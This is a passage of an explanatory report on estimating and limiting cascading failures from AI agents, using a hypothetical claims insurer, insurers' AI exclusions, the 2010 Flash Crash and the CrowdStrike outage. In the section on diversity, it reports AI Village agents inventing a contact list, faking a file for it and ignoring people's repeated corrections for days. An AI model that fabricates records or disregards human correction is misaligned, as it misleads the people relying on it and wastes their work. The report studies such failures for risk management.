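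More seriously, nobody has good grounds for estimating the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues accept that people have very little idea what value to give it. In their example, the total probability of disaster would be about two in a billion if that chance were one in a million, but about one in 10,000 if it were one in ten. The formula is therefore better for showing that an estimate is too low than for finding the right one. Independent analyses can help, because a disaster then requires all of them to be wrong. The Large Hadron Collider's safety case used three arguments in this way, each intended to hold if the previous one failed.

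The correction can be very large, as it is for the insurer's fault tree. When the analyst treated all errors as independent, the chance of a large failure on a given day had about a thousand zeros after the decimal point. The event tree, which allowed for changed forms, gave about one day in 4,000. Even if the analyst saw only a one in a million chance that errors were linked in that way, the first estimate would have to rise to about one in 4 billion a day. The event tree's estimate would change much less. It gives a chance of about 9% a year, and if there is a 10% chance that the tree is wrong, the total must be between about 8% and 18%, whatever the chance of a large failure is in that case.

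### Outcomes that nobody has listed

In the examples so far, people knew what they were assigning a probability to. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that the most advanced AI systems present a harder problem, because many of the harms they could cause have never happened and no one has thought of them. This is *radical uncertainty*, in which even the list of possible outcomes is incomplete. By contrast, doctors may not know how often a new drug will damage the liver, but they know what liver damage is, how to detect it and roughly what it costs.

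A defender of Savage could add "anything else" to the list and give it a probability. The probabilities would then add up to one, but the analyst still wouldn't know how large a probability to give "anything else" or how much damage it would do.

Whether a cascade involves radical uncertainty depends partly on how the analyst defines it. The claims insurer defined a large failure as a day with at least 1,000 wrong decisions, so the outcome is clear even if some of the paths to it are not. Its routine errors can be treated statistically, and a test could improve the estimate of how often its agent misreads new forms. The late hospital referrals were an unlisted part of the problem until someone thought of them. The claim by Carpenter and colleagues is much stronger for a general-purpose model, whose serious harms cannot be defined so briefly.

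They propose a way to make the list longer. One team writes detailed stories of disasters that have not happened. A separate group of insurance underwriters, whose job is to assess and price risks, estimates how often each would occur and how much it would cost. The first team publishes the results, writes another story and repeats the process. The expected yearly loss from the imagined disasters is the sum, over all the stories, of

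frequency × average loss

Suppose that the underwriters expect a faulty model update to cause $500 million of losses once in 50 years, and a worse failure to cause $4 billion once in 200 years. The expected losses are $10 million and $20 million a year, which add up to $30 million. An analyst who relied on past losses and had only an even chance of thinking of each scenario unaided would miss $15 million of this on average. Adding the two expected losses is valid only if the scenarios don't overlap. Carpenter and colleagues also assume that the average loss is finite, which may not be true if the distribution of losses has a heavy tail.

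The proposal is modelled on an exercise that the US government already requires. Under its terrorism insurance programme, the government asked insurers to imagine a car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. The bomb contained 100 pounds of TNT and 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium, and the wind blew to the north-east at 5 to 10 miles per hour. Insurers had to estimate what they would pay for damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers.

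This is a good precedent for estimating losses, because an insurer can look up which buildings it covers in Atlanta. But the exercise didn't address how likely the bomb was, so it is a poor guide to estimating frequency. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can check estimates for disasters that don't happen, and they assume that the underwriters' errors average out to zero. If all the underwriters were ten times too optimistic, more rounds would not correct them. The participants also can't tell how many disasters they have failed to imagine, and a long list might make them overconfident. The process should produce better lists, and perhaps better estimates of damage, but an underwriter's estimate of frequency is still a Knightian estimate.

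### What insurance companies did

Insurers must decide whether to cover losses caused by AI, and their decisions give some evidence about which losses they think they can measure. RAND researchers read insurers' filings with US regulators for a report published in September 2026. *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (Hinton, 2026) reports that they found some insurers that exclude AI losses, some that explicitly cover them, and a larger group whose policies don't mention AI.

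W. R. Berkley sought the broadest exclusion, which would bar claims linked to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, even where AI was a minor part of a product, according to Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi billion dollar risks emerge*. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* reports that AIG and Great American also asked regulators to let them exclude AI liabilities, although AIG said it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions immediately. In January 2026, Verisk, whose standard wording appears in most American property and casualty policies, introduced optional exclusions for injury and damage caused by generative AI. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, quotes a lawyer who sees more and more insurers applying to use Verisk's exclusions. RAND had no data on how many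 insurers had added them to policies.

Other insurers sell cover for some of the same losses. Munich Re insures companies against models that perform badly, produce false information or show bias, and specialist firms such as Armilla offer separate AI policies. Cyber insurers have mostly explained how their existing wording applies to AI instead of adding exclusions, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026).

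Many of the warnings concern losses that happen together. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company's malfunctioning agent, but not a failure at an AI supplier that caused a thousand losses at once (1,000 or 10,000 claims, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI related risks from corporate policies*). Marketing AI Institute reports that Chubb covers some AI risks but excludes "widespread" incidents in which one model's failure affects many clients. In August 2026, parts of the industry were discussing similar exclusions, according to a Verisk executive cited in a Reuters story in Claims Journal. Using several suppliers may not solve the problem. Rosanes (2026), in *Switching AI providers does not make clients' risks independent*, reports a warning from Zurich and the University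 of St. Gallen that losses can spread even between clients of different AI providers. This warning fits the finding that different language models often make the same mistakes.

Exclusions for widespread incidents are consistent with Carpenter and colleagues' argument, but they don't prove that nobody can estimate the probability of such incidents. Insurers would have reason to avoid simultaneous losses even if they knew the probability exactly. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies for $1 million each, and knows that the one model they all use will fail all of them once in 100 years. The expected loss is only $10 million a year, but the insurer must be able to pay $1 billion in the year it happens. Knight's champagne makers could treat burst bottles as a fixed cost because the bottles didn't all burst in the same year.

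Claims Journal reports that insurers have relatively little claims data on losses driven by AI. The data that exist mostly describe other problems. Of 713 generative AI incidents that RAND examined in a public database, 84% involved misinformation and deepfakes, while 60% of 249 lawsuits concerned intellectual property or how developers had trained their models. Neither group helps much in estimating how often one model's failure would disrupt a thousand companies. Some relevant losses may also be hard to find. *AI losses are hiding inside existing policies, Allianz Commercial warns* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that confirmed AI claims understate insurers' exposure because other losses fall under policies for cyberattacks, company directors and general liability. No one can classify a claim correctly unless its cause is recorded.

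An estimate of damage can't replace a missing probability. AIUC, which sells AI insurance and so has a financial interest in the subject, estimates that an AI catastrophe could cause about $100 billion in direct damage, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*. The expected loss would be $1 billion a year if that happened once in 100 years, but $10 million a year if it happened once in 10,000 years.

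The legal scholars Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, think the worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated. They expect AI insurance to grow as cyber insurance did, which also started small. They value the American cyber market at $16.6 billion. That is hard to reconcile with Munich Re's estimate of nearly $15 billion for the whole world, but either figure shows that insurers are willing to cover cyber risk. The comparison is fair for losses that strike one company at a time, but it is less reassuring for widespread losses, because cyber insurers have also limited their coverage of those. Since 2023, for example, Lloyd's of London has required its insurers to exclude the most damaging state-backed attacks from standalone cyber policies.

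Selling a policy doesn't require a precise probability either. If an insurer charges $50,000 for a policy that pays $1 million after a specified failure, it presumably thinks the chance of paying is below 5%, but it might think the chance is 4% or 0.01%. Ramsey was right that the price reveals something about the insurer's beliefs, but here that is only an upper limit on the probability.

The policy also makes the problem smaller by naming the failures it covers and capping the payment. This creates something close to one of Savage's small worlds, in which the insurer doesn't have to list everything that AI might do, though somebody still bears the losses left out. Most policies, however, don't mention AI, many because they were written before anyone had considered such losses, and RAND expects the omission to lead to disputes. Even insurers that are thinking about the problem have not settled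 who pays. AXA XL has published four AI loss scenarios, including an outage at a critical AI supplier, but Hinton (2026), in *One AI Failure, Four Policies*, points out that the insurer doesn't say which policies would respond to each. An insurer with a thousand policies that don't mention AI could not calculate its expected loss from such an outage even if it knew the exact probability, because it doesn't yet know which claims it would have to pay.

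## Designing and deciding without a reliable number

An insurer still has to process claims even if it can't say how likely a large failure is. It can change the system so that less depends on that probability, and it can choose between options with a rule that doesn't need a precise estimate.

### Loosening the links

Most useful changes make it harder for a disturbance to pass from one part to the next before someone can step in. For the claims insurer, they might look like this:

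| Measure | Link it loosens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Delay: hold letters and payments for a day | From an agent's error to the customer | Every customer waits |
| Automatic pause: stop sending refusals to one hospital's patients if the number triples | From one wrong decision to the next | False alarms hold up correct decisions |
| Load shedding: set unusual claims aside when there are too many | From a surge in work to errors and overloaded staff | Customers with unusual claims wait longest |
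| Isolation: give each hospital chain its own queue | From one chain's forms to everyone else's claims | Spare capacity in one queue can't help another |
| Staged release: try a new model on 1% of claims | From a bad update to the whole day's work | Improvements arrive late |
| Diversity: let the checker look up policy dates itself | From an agent's error to the same error in the checker | A second source of data to maintain |
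| Undo: keep old files and a right to cancel payments | From a wrong decision to lasting harm | Storage, and terms that the bank must accept |

A delay is useful only if somebody checks the work in the meantime. Suppose a hospital chain sends 150 claims an hour on a new form, the first agent misreads all of them, and staff who watch the refusals take eight hours to notice. Without a delay, 1,200 wrong refusals go out. A four-hour delay cuts that to 600, and an eight-hour delay cuts it to zero. But if staff learn of the problem only from customers' complaints, the complaints are delayed too, and 1,200 wrong refusals still go out.

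*Load shedding* means deliberately dropping some of the work to save the rest. In the earlier example of three power lines, losing one leaves the other two with 90 MW each, above their limit of 80 MW. If the operator immediately cuts off customers who use 30 of the 180 MW, each remaining line carries 75 MW and stays in service. Load shedding works against overload, but it could not stop the Spanish blackout of April 2025, which was caused by excessive voltage.

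An insurer could shed load by postponing unusual claims. On the storm day described earlier, handling only routine claims would cut the model's error rate from 2.5% to 0.5%, but 4,000 customers would have to wait, many of them with storm damage. Reid and colleagues recommend a similar limit for people who supervise agents. The organisation sets a maximum number of cases per reviewer and, when the queue exceeds it, slows the agents down, pauses the less important ones or brings in more reviewers. Waymo in effect shed load when it paused its San Francisco taxi service, though only after a backlog had formed.

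In the ground stop of November 2026, isolation worked. L3Harris stabilised the network by blocking traffic from two sites, but it took people hours to reach that point. An insurer that wants to isolate one hospital chain's claims quickly has to build the separate queues beforehand.

### The five-second pause

On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, was down as much as 1,010 points, or about 9%, and rebounded within minutes. An automated trading program set off this *Flash Crash*, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

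In markets, such a cascade can spread through *stop orders*, which many investors place to sell automatically once the price falls to a chosen level. Each sale can push the price down to the level that triggers the next investor's order. CME Group, which runs a large futures exchange in Chicago, had a safeguard against this. If a run of stop orders would have moved the price of its main stock index contract by more than six points, about 0.6% that day, its computers stopped completing trades for a few seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, which gave buyers time to arrive.

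The pause began at 2:45:28 p.m. Eastern time and lasted five seconds. According to CME Group's *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010), the contract reached its low for the day at that moment and then began to climb. The pause was long for this market, where about 920 contracts changed hands every second over those five minutes.

CME Group was describing its own safeguard, and the price might have recovered without it. But the timing suggests that the pause helped, and FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that a committee advising the regulators also thought it had worked well. The committee warned that five seconds might be too short if major news caused the next fall.

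Another safeguard worked less well the same afternoon. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in individual shares that were falling too fast, including Procter & Gamble at 2:45:52 and the consulting firm Accenture at 2:46:10. Orders then went to other exchanges, which had not slowed trading and had fewer buyers. Procter & Gamble reached its low 83 seconds after trading in it was slowed. Accenture, a large and solvent company, traded at one cent 104 seconds after trading in it was slowed.

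In June 2010 regulators approved a rule requiring all American exchanges to stop trading a share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within the previous five. AI agents that work across several companies' platforms have no equivalent. Reid and colleagues point out that no single operator can halt a cascade that spreads through shared infrastructure, and that it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it tried.

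### One file on eight million computers

CrowdStrike makes Falcon, software that watches computers for signs of attack. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company sent Windows machines a small file of new detection rules, and the file made them crash. CrowdStrike withdrew it at 05:27, but by then more than eight million devices had crashed, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*.

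The new type of rule could examine 21 pieces of information, but the software on each computer supplied only 20. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that earlier rules had accepted any value for the 21st, so the software never tried to read it. A rule in the July file required a particular value, so the software tried to read past the end of its list, and Windows crashed.

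CrowdStrike checked such files with a program before release, but that program was also written on the assumption that the software would supply 21 values. Twelve automated test cases had missed the problem because all of them accepted anything as the 21st value. Several earlier files had worked on customers' machines, but they hadn't used the 21st value, so their success was no evidence that a file using it would work.

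CrowdStrike fixed these faults and changed how it releases rules. It now sends each new file to a small group of machines, then to successively larger groups, or *rings*. After each step it waits, collects data and withdraws the file if something looks wrong. Customers can also choose when and where to accept new rules. Microsoft now requires gradual release, monitoring and incident rehearsals from security companies in its programme, according to *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025). CrowdStrike says it meets the new requirements. Microsoft's David Weston says in CRN's *Microsoft OS Security CVP Weston Is Working With Competitors* that dozens of companies now comply and that some are taking longer.

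Staged release limits how many customers one mistake can affect. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of machines and waited two hours, the same 78-minute response would have limited the damage to roughly 80,000 machines, and nobody would have needed to know the probability of a bad file. However, the other 99% would have gone without the new protection for two hours, which matters if attackers are already using the technique it detects.

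It also works best for failures that appear quickly. A crashed computer is obvious within minutes. If the insurer tried a new language model on 1% of claims for a week, it would probably notice a model that refused everything, but not one that would misread a form the hospital chain planned to introduce in March.

Repairing the machines took much longer than withdrawing the file. CrowdStrike's *Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024) told customers they didn't need to do anything to machines that had not loaded the file, but a machine that kept crashing could not stay online long enough to receive the good version. About 99% of the usual number of Windows machines were back online by 29 July, ten days later. Microsoft has since built a way to send repairs to a computer that cannot start normally. It is also helping security companies move their software out of the *kernel*, the core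 of Windows, where a fault can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike supports the move but says the kernel lets its software start early and detect more of what an attacker does, so some of that protection may be hard to keep.

An agent's actions are hardest to undo once they have had effects outside the organisation. An insurer can restore a file in seconds, but it can't recall a payment without the bank's help, and a patient may already have cancelled an operation by the time a correction arrives. Reid and colleagues therefore suggest agreeing on cancellation periods before agents start making commitments to other companies.

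### Diversity that reaches the facts

CrowdStrike's checker failed because it relied on the same wrong assumption as the file. An insurer could try to avoid this by running its checker on another company's model, but different models make some of the same errors, and a second model given the same faulty file may reach the same wrong conclusion.

Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a chat. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event when one of them, running on OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. An agent running on Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a plausible name for the list. The others treated the file as proof that the list existed and searched for it for four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. Each agent spent more than eight hours on the search.

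Different models didn't help because they all relied on the same file. A checker that looked up the policy date in the insurer's own database would catch a misread date, even if it used the same model as the first agent. A few lines of ordinary code that compared the two dates would also catch it. Giving the checker independent access to the facts probably helps more than using a model from a different supplier, although the database can also be wrong.

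### When a few more links help

Loosening links is not always right, because a link can also help. Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011), in *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, simulated two networks of 2,000 nodes, where each node had three links inside its own network. They added units of load one at a time to random nodes. When a node's load reached its number of links, the node passed one unit along each link, which could overload its neighbours. Each unit had a 1% chance of disappearing on the way.

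The researchers then gave some nodes an extra link to the other network. As the share of nodes with such a link rose from 0.1% to about 7.5%, the chance that more than half of a given network would overload in one cascade fell by about 70%, because the neighbouring network absorbed the excess load. Beyond that point the chance rose again, because load could flow back more easily and cascades could spread in from the neighbouring network.

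The best number of links between the networks also depends on whether the goal is to protect one network or the whole system. Small cascades became more common with every added link. The largest cascades across the two networks together also grew, mainly because the new links let the whole system carry more load. When the researchers redirected existing links instead of adding new ones, that growth largely disappeared. The best number may also differ between the two networks. When nodes in one network had three internal links and nodes in the other had four, the first did best with links to the other network on about 5% of its nodes, and the second with such links on about 30%.

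Watts's threshold model shows the opposite pattern, and in Buldyrev and colleagues' model of interdependent networks, connections add risk without providing any help. Before adding or cutting a link, an analyst therefore needs to know whether the part at the other end can take on extra work or only adds a dependency. Brummitt and colleagues also tested their model on maps of two real grids in the south-eastern United States, joined by eight links, and found a similar benefit from sparse connections. But the model ignores the physics of electricity, so a grid operator should not use its 7.5% figure as a target.

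### Safeguards that cause accidents

Every measure in the insurer's table adds a part, a rule or a queue that can fail or interact with something else. Perrow would expect some accidents in a complex system to begin with its safety equipment, as happened with CrowdStrike's security software.

Market pauses give a clearer example. On 24 August 2015, safeguards at the New York Stock Exchange kept many shares from trading when the market opened, including nearly half of those held by exchange-traded funds (funds that trade like shares). Traders could not easily tell what the funds were worth, and some fund prices fell so fast that they set off further safeguards. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports 1,278 trading halts, 1,058 of them in 327 exchange-traded products. The missing prices can't explain all the volatility, since a large fund that follows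 the Nasdaq 100 index was also extremely volatile even though every share listed on Nasdaq had opened on time.

A trading pause can also change behaviour before it begins. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models a market that closes if prices fall far enough. In the model, prices become more volatile as they approach that point, which makes the closure more likely. Economists call this the *magnet effect*. In January 2016 China introduced a 15-minute halt after a 5% move and closure for the day after a 7% move. Trading stopped on two of the first four days, and the authorities abolished the system, as MIT Sloan recounts. Researchers disagree about whether the magnet effect was to blame.

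The insurer's one-day hold could also cause errors. In the late-referral example, 1,200 wrong refusals went out because nobody withdrew the queued letters after the files changed. A longer hold gives more files time to change. The insurer would need to check each file again just before sending its letter, which adds another step that can go wrong.

False alarms are another problem. An automatic pause that misfires on 1% of days would stop the insurer's work about 40 times in 11 years, the expected time between large failures according to the event tree. By then, the staff may have learned to restart the work without checking why it stopped.

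These are good reasons to prefer simple limits where they are enough. A cap on each payment adds very little to the map, while an automatic pause has to measure something, interpret it and act. The objection means that a safeguard belongs on the map and in the tests, like any other part. It does not show that systems would be safer with no safeguards, and the 2010 pause is decent evidence against that view.

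### Pay at once or wait a day

Suppose the claims insurer can either pay automatically, sending each decision as soon as the checker passes it, or hold payments and letters for a day while staff look for odd patterns. The hold costs $1 million a year in wages and lost customers. A large failure costs $10 million if decisions go out at once and $2 million if staff can cancel most of them first. With *f* large failures a year, the average yearly costs in millions of dollars are

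pay automatically: 10*f*

hold for a day: 1 + 2*f*

The two are equal when *f* is 0.125, or one large failure every eight years. The event tree put *f* at 0.09, but that depended on a guess that the first agent misreads 5% of new forms. Suppose the analyst thinks the true share could be anywhere from 1% to 20%.

| New forms misread | Large failures per year | Pay automatically | Hold for a day |
|---|---|---|---|
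| 1% | 0.018 | $0.18 million | $1.04 million |
| 5% | 0.09 | $0.90 million | $1.18 million |
| 20% | 0.36 | $3.60 million | $1.72 million |

*Expected value* means choosing the option with the best average result. If the analyst uses the 5% guess, paying automatically costs $280,000 a year less than holding. If the analyst gives 1%, 5% and 20% equal chances, the average share of misread forms is 8.7%. Paying automatically then costs $1.56 million and holding costs $1.31 million, so holding becomes the better choice. The average can be very different from the most likely value when most of the range lies above that value.

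The *maxmin* rule selects the option with the better worst case. Both options are at their worst at 20%, where the hold costs $1.72 million and the alternative costs $3.60 million, so the rule selects the hold.

With *robust satisficing*, the insurer sets a limit on what it can tolerate and picks the option that stays within that limit over the widest range of assumptions. The economist Herbert Simon used "satisficing" for choosing something good enough instead of searching for the best. If the insurer can accept an average cost of $2 million a year, automatic payment is acceptable as long as the agent misreads no more than about 11% of new forms. The hold is acceptable up to about 28%, so the insurer would choose the hold. If the limit is $1.2 million, automatic payment is acceptable up to 6.7% and the hold only up to 5.6%, so the insurer would choose automatic payment.

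Robust satisficing therefore agrees with maxmin at one loss limit and with the 5% expected-value calculation at the other. It is useful because managers usually know more about the losses they can bear than about how often an untested agent will fail. It also doesn't need an upper end for the range, which is the least reliable number in the maxmin calculation. But it ignores how well an option performs within the loss limit. With a $2 million limit, it favours the hold even if the agent misreads only 1% of new forms, in which case the hold costs $860,000 a year more. With several uncertain inputs, someone also has to decide how to compare a wide range for one with a wide range for another.

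All the figures in the table are averages, so they don't show how much the insurer could lose in a single bad year. In a year with one large failure, it loses $10 million if it pays automatically and $3 million if it holds. If a loss of $5 million would bankrupt it, the hold is the better choice even if paying automatically has the lower average loss.

### The case against too much caution

The economist John Harsanyi criticised rules based only on the worst outcome with the example of a New Yorker with two job offers, a dull, badly paid one at home and a much better one in Chicago. Anyone following such a rule would stay in New York because the plane to Chicago might crash. The maxmin rule used here is milder because it is based on the worst probability in a range, not just the worst outcome. But it has the same weakness when analysts widen the range to include every frightening possibility.

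Analysts also easily overlook the bad outcomes of the cautious option. The insurer's hold makes 10,000 customers a day wait an extra day, or 3.65 million days of waiting a year. Suppose that, in the worst case, enough of them leave to raise the cost of the hold from $1 million to $4 million a year. The hold's worst result is then $4.72 million, and maxmin favours automatic payment. The rule had seemed cautious only because the analyst had imagined bad outcomes for automatic payment and not for the hold.

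The insurer pays for the hold even if the failure never comes. If the event tree is right, it spends about $11 million on the hold between one large failure and the next, and saves $8 million when the next one comes. The hold may still be worthwhile for a company that could not survive the larger loss, or whose failures would harm people other than its shareholders, but otherwise it wastes money.

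The FAA faces a similar choice. After the ground stop, it paused the installation of new routers (Richardson, 2026, *FAA halting installation of new routers after communications failure*; Walker, 2026, *FAA pauses tech upgrade linked to nationwide ground stop*). Pausing was sensible while nobody knew what had gone wrong. But some of the network's older equipment could not handle the flood of messages, and a long pause would probably keep such equipment in service longer.

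A temporary delay is easiest to defend when it will produce information. If the insurer holds payments for three months while it tests the first agent on 400 altered forms, it spends $250,000 and may learn whether the agent misreads closer to 1% or 20% of them. It can then decide again with much better evidence.

### What a reviewer should ask for

A company that wants to deploy agents may give a reviewer a single figure for the risk of a large failure. Before accepting it, the reviewer should ask for the following:

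1. A definition of the failure and a map of everything that the agents share, including models, files, passwords, suppliers and the people who answer their questions.
2. The number of trials behind each failure rate, with the model version, the instructions and the mix of inputs. If there were no failures, the reviewer needs the upper bound and not a zero.
3. The fault tree or event tree that combines the rates, along with known dangers that it leaves out.
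4. A measurement of how often the agents and their checker make the same mistake, using real errors. If nobody has measured this, the calculation should cover a range of overlaps.
5. Tests of the whole system with planted faults, such as a missing agent, a late reply or two tools that contradict each other. The results should show whether the fault died out or grew.
6. Evidence that the human reviewers can cope on the busiest day. Reid and colleagues suggest slipping known errors into their normal work and comparing what they catch with what careful reviewers find when they have enough time.
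7. The range of answers that results from changing the least certain inputs by plausible amounts, and a note of which inputs came from records, which from tests and which from someone's judgment.
8. The most damage that the system could do before anyone stopped it, and the result of a rehearsal in which staff stopped it and reversed its actions.

Few companies could supply all of this today, and the fourth and seventh items will often show that the original figure was too precise. Reid and colleagues observe that many agent systems never get beyond trials because reviewers won't approve behaviour that nobody can list in advance. Companies usually respond by restricting the agents until an ordinary risk assessment can cover what they do. They could also treat an agent somewhat like an apprentice and give it more freedom as evidence accumulates, although nobody can hold an AI system responsible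 for its mistakes as they could a person.

The eighth item can sometimes make up for gaps in the others. If the insurer limits its agents to deciding 900 claims a day, they can't make 1,000 wrong decisions in a day, regardless of form changes, model updates or how much their errors overlap. The reviewer could approve a version with this limit without knowing the probability of a large failure. The insurer would still need to test the agents on changed forms before raising the limit, because the forms change four times a year and three months of normal work would probably include only one change.
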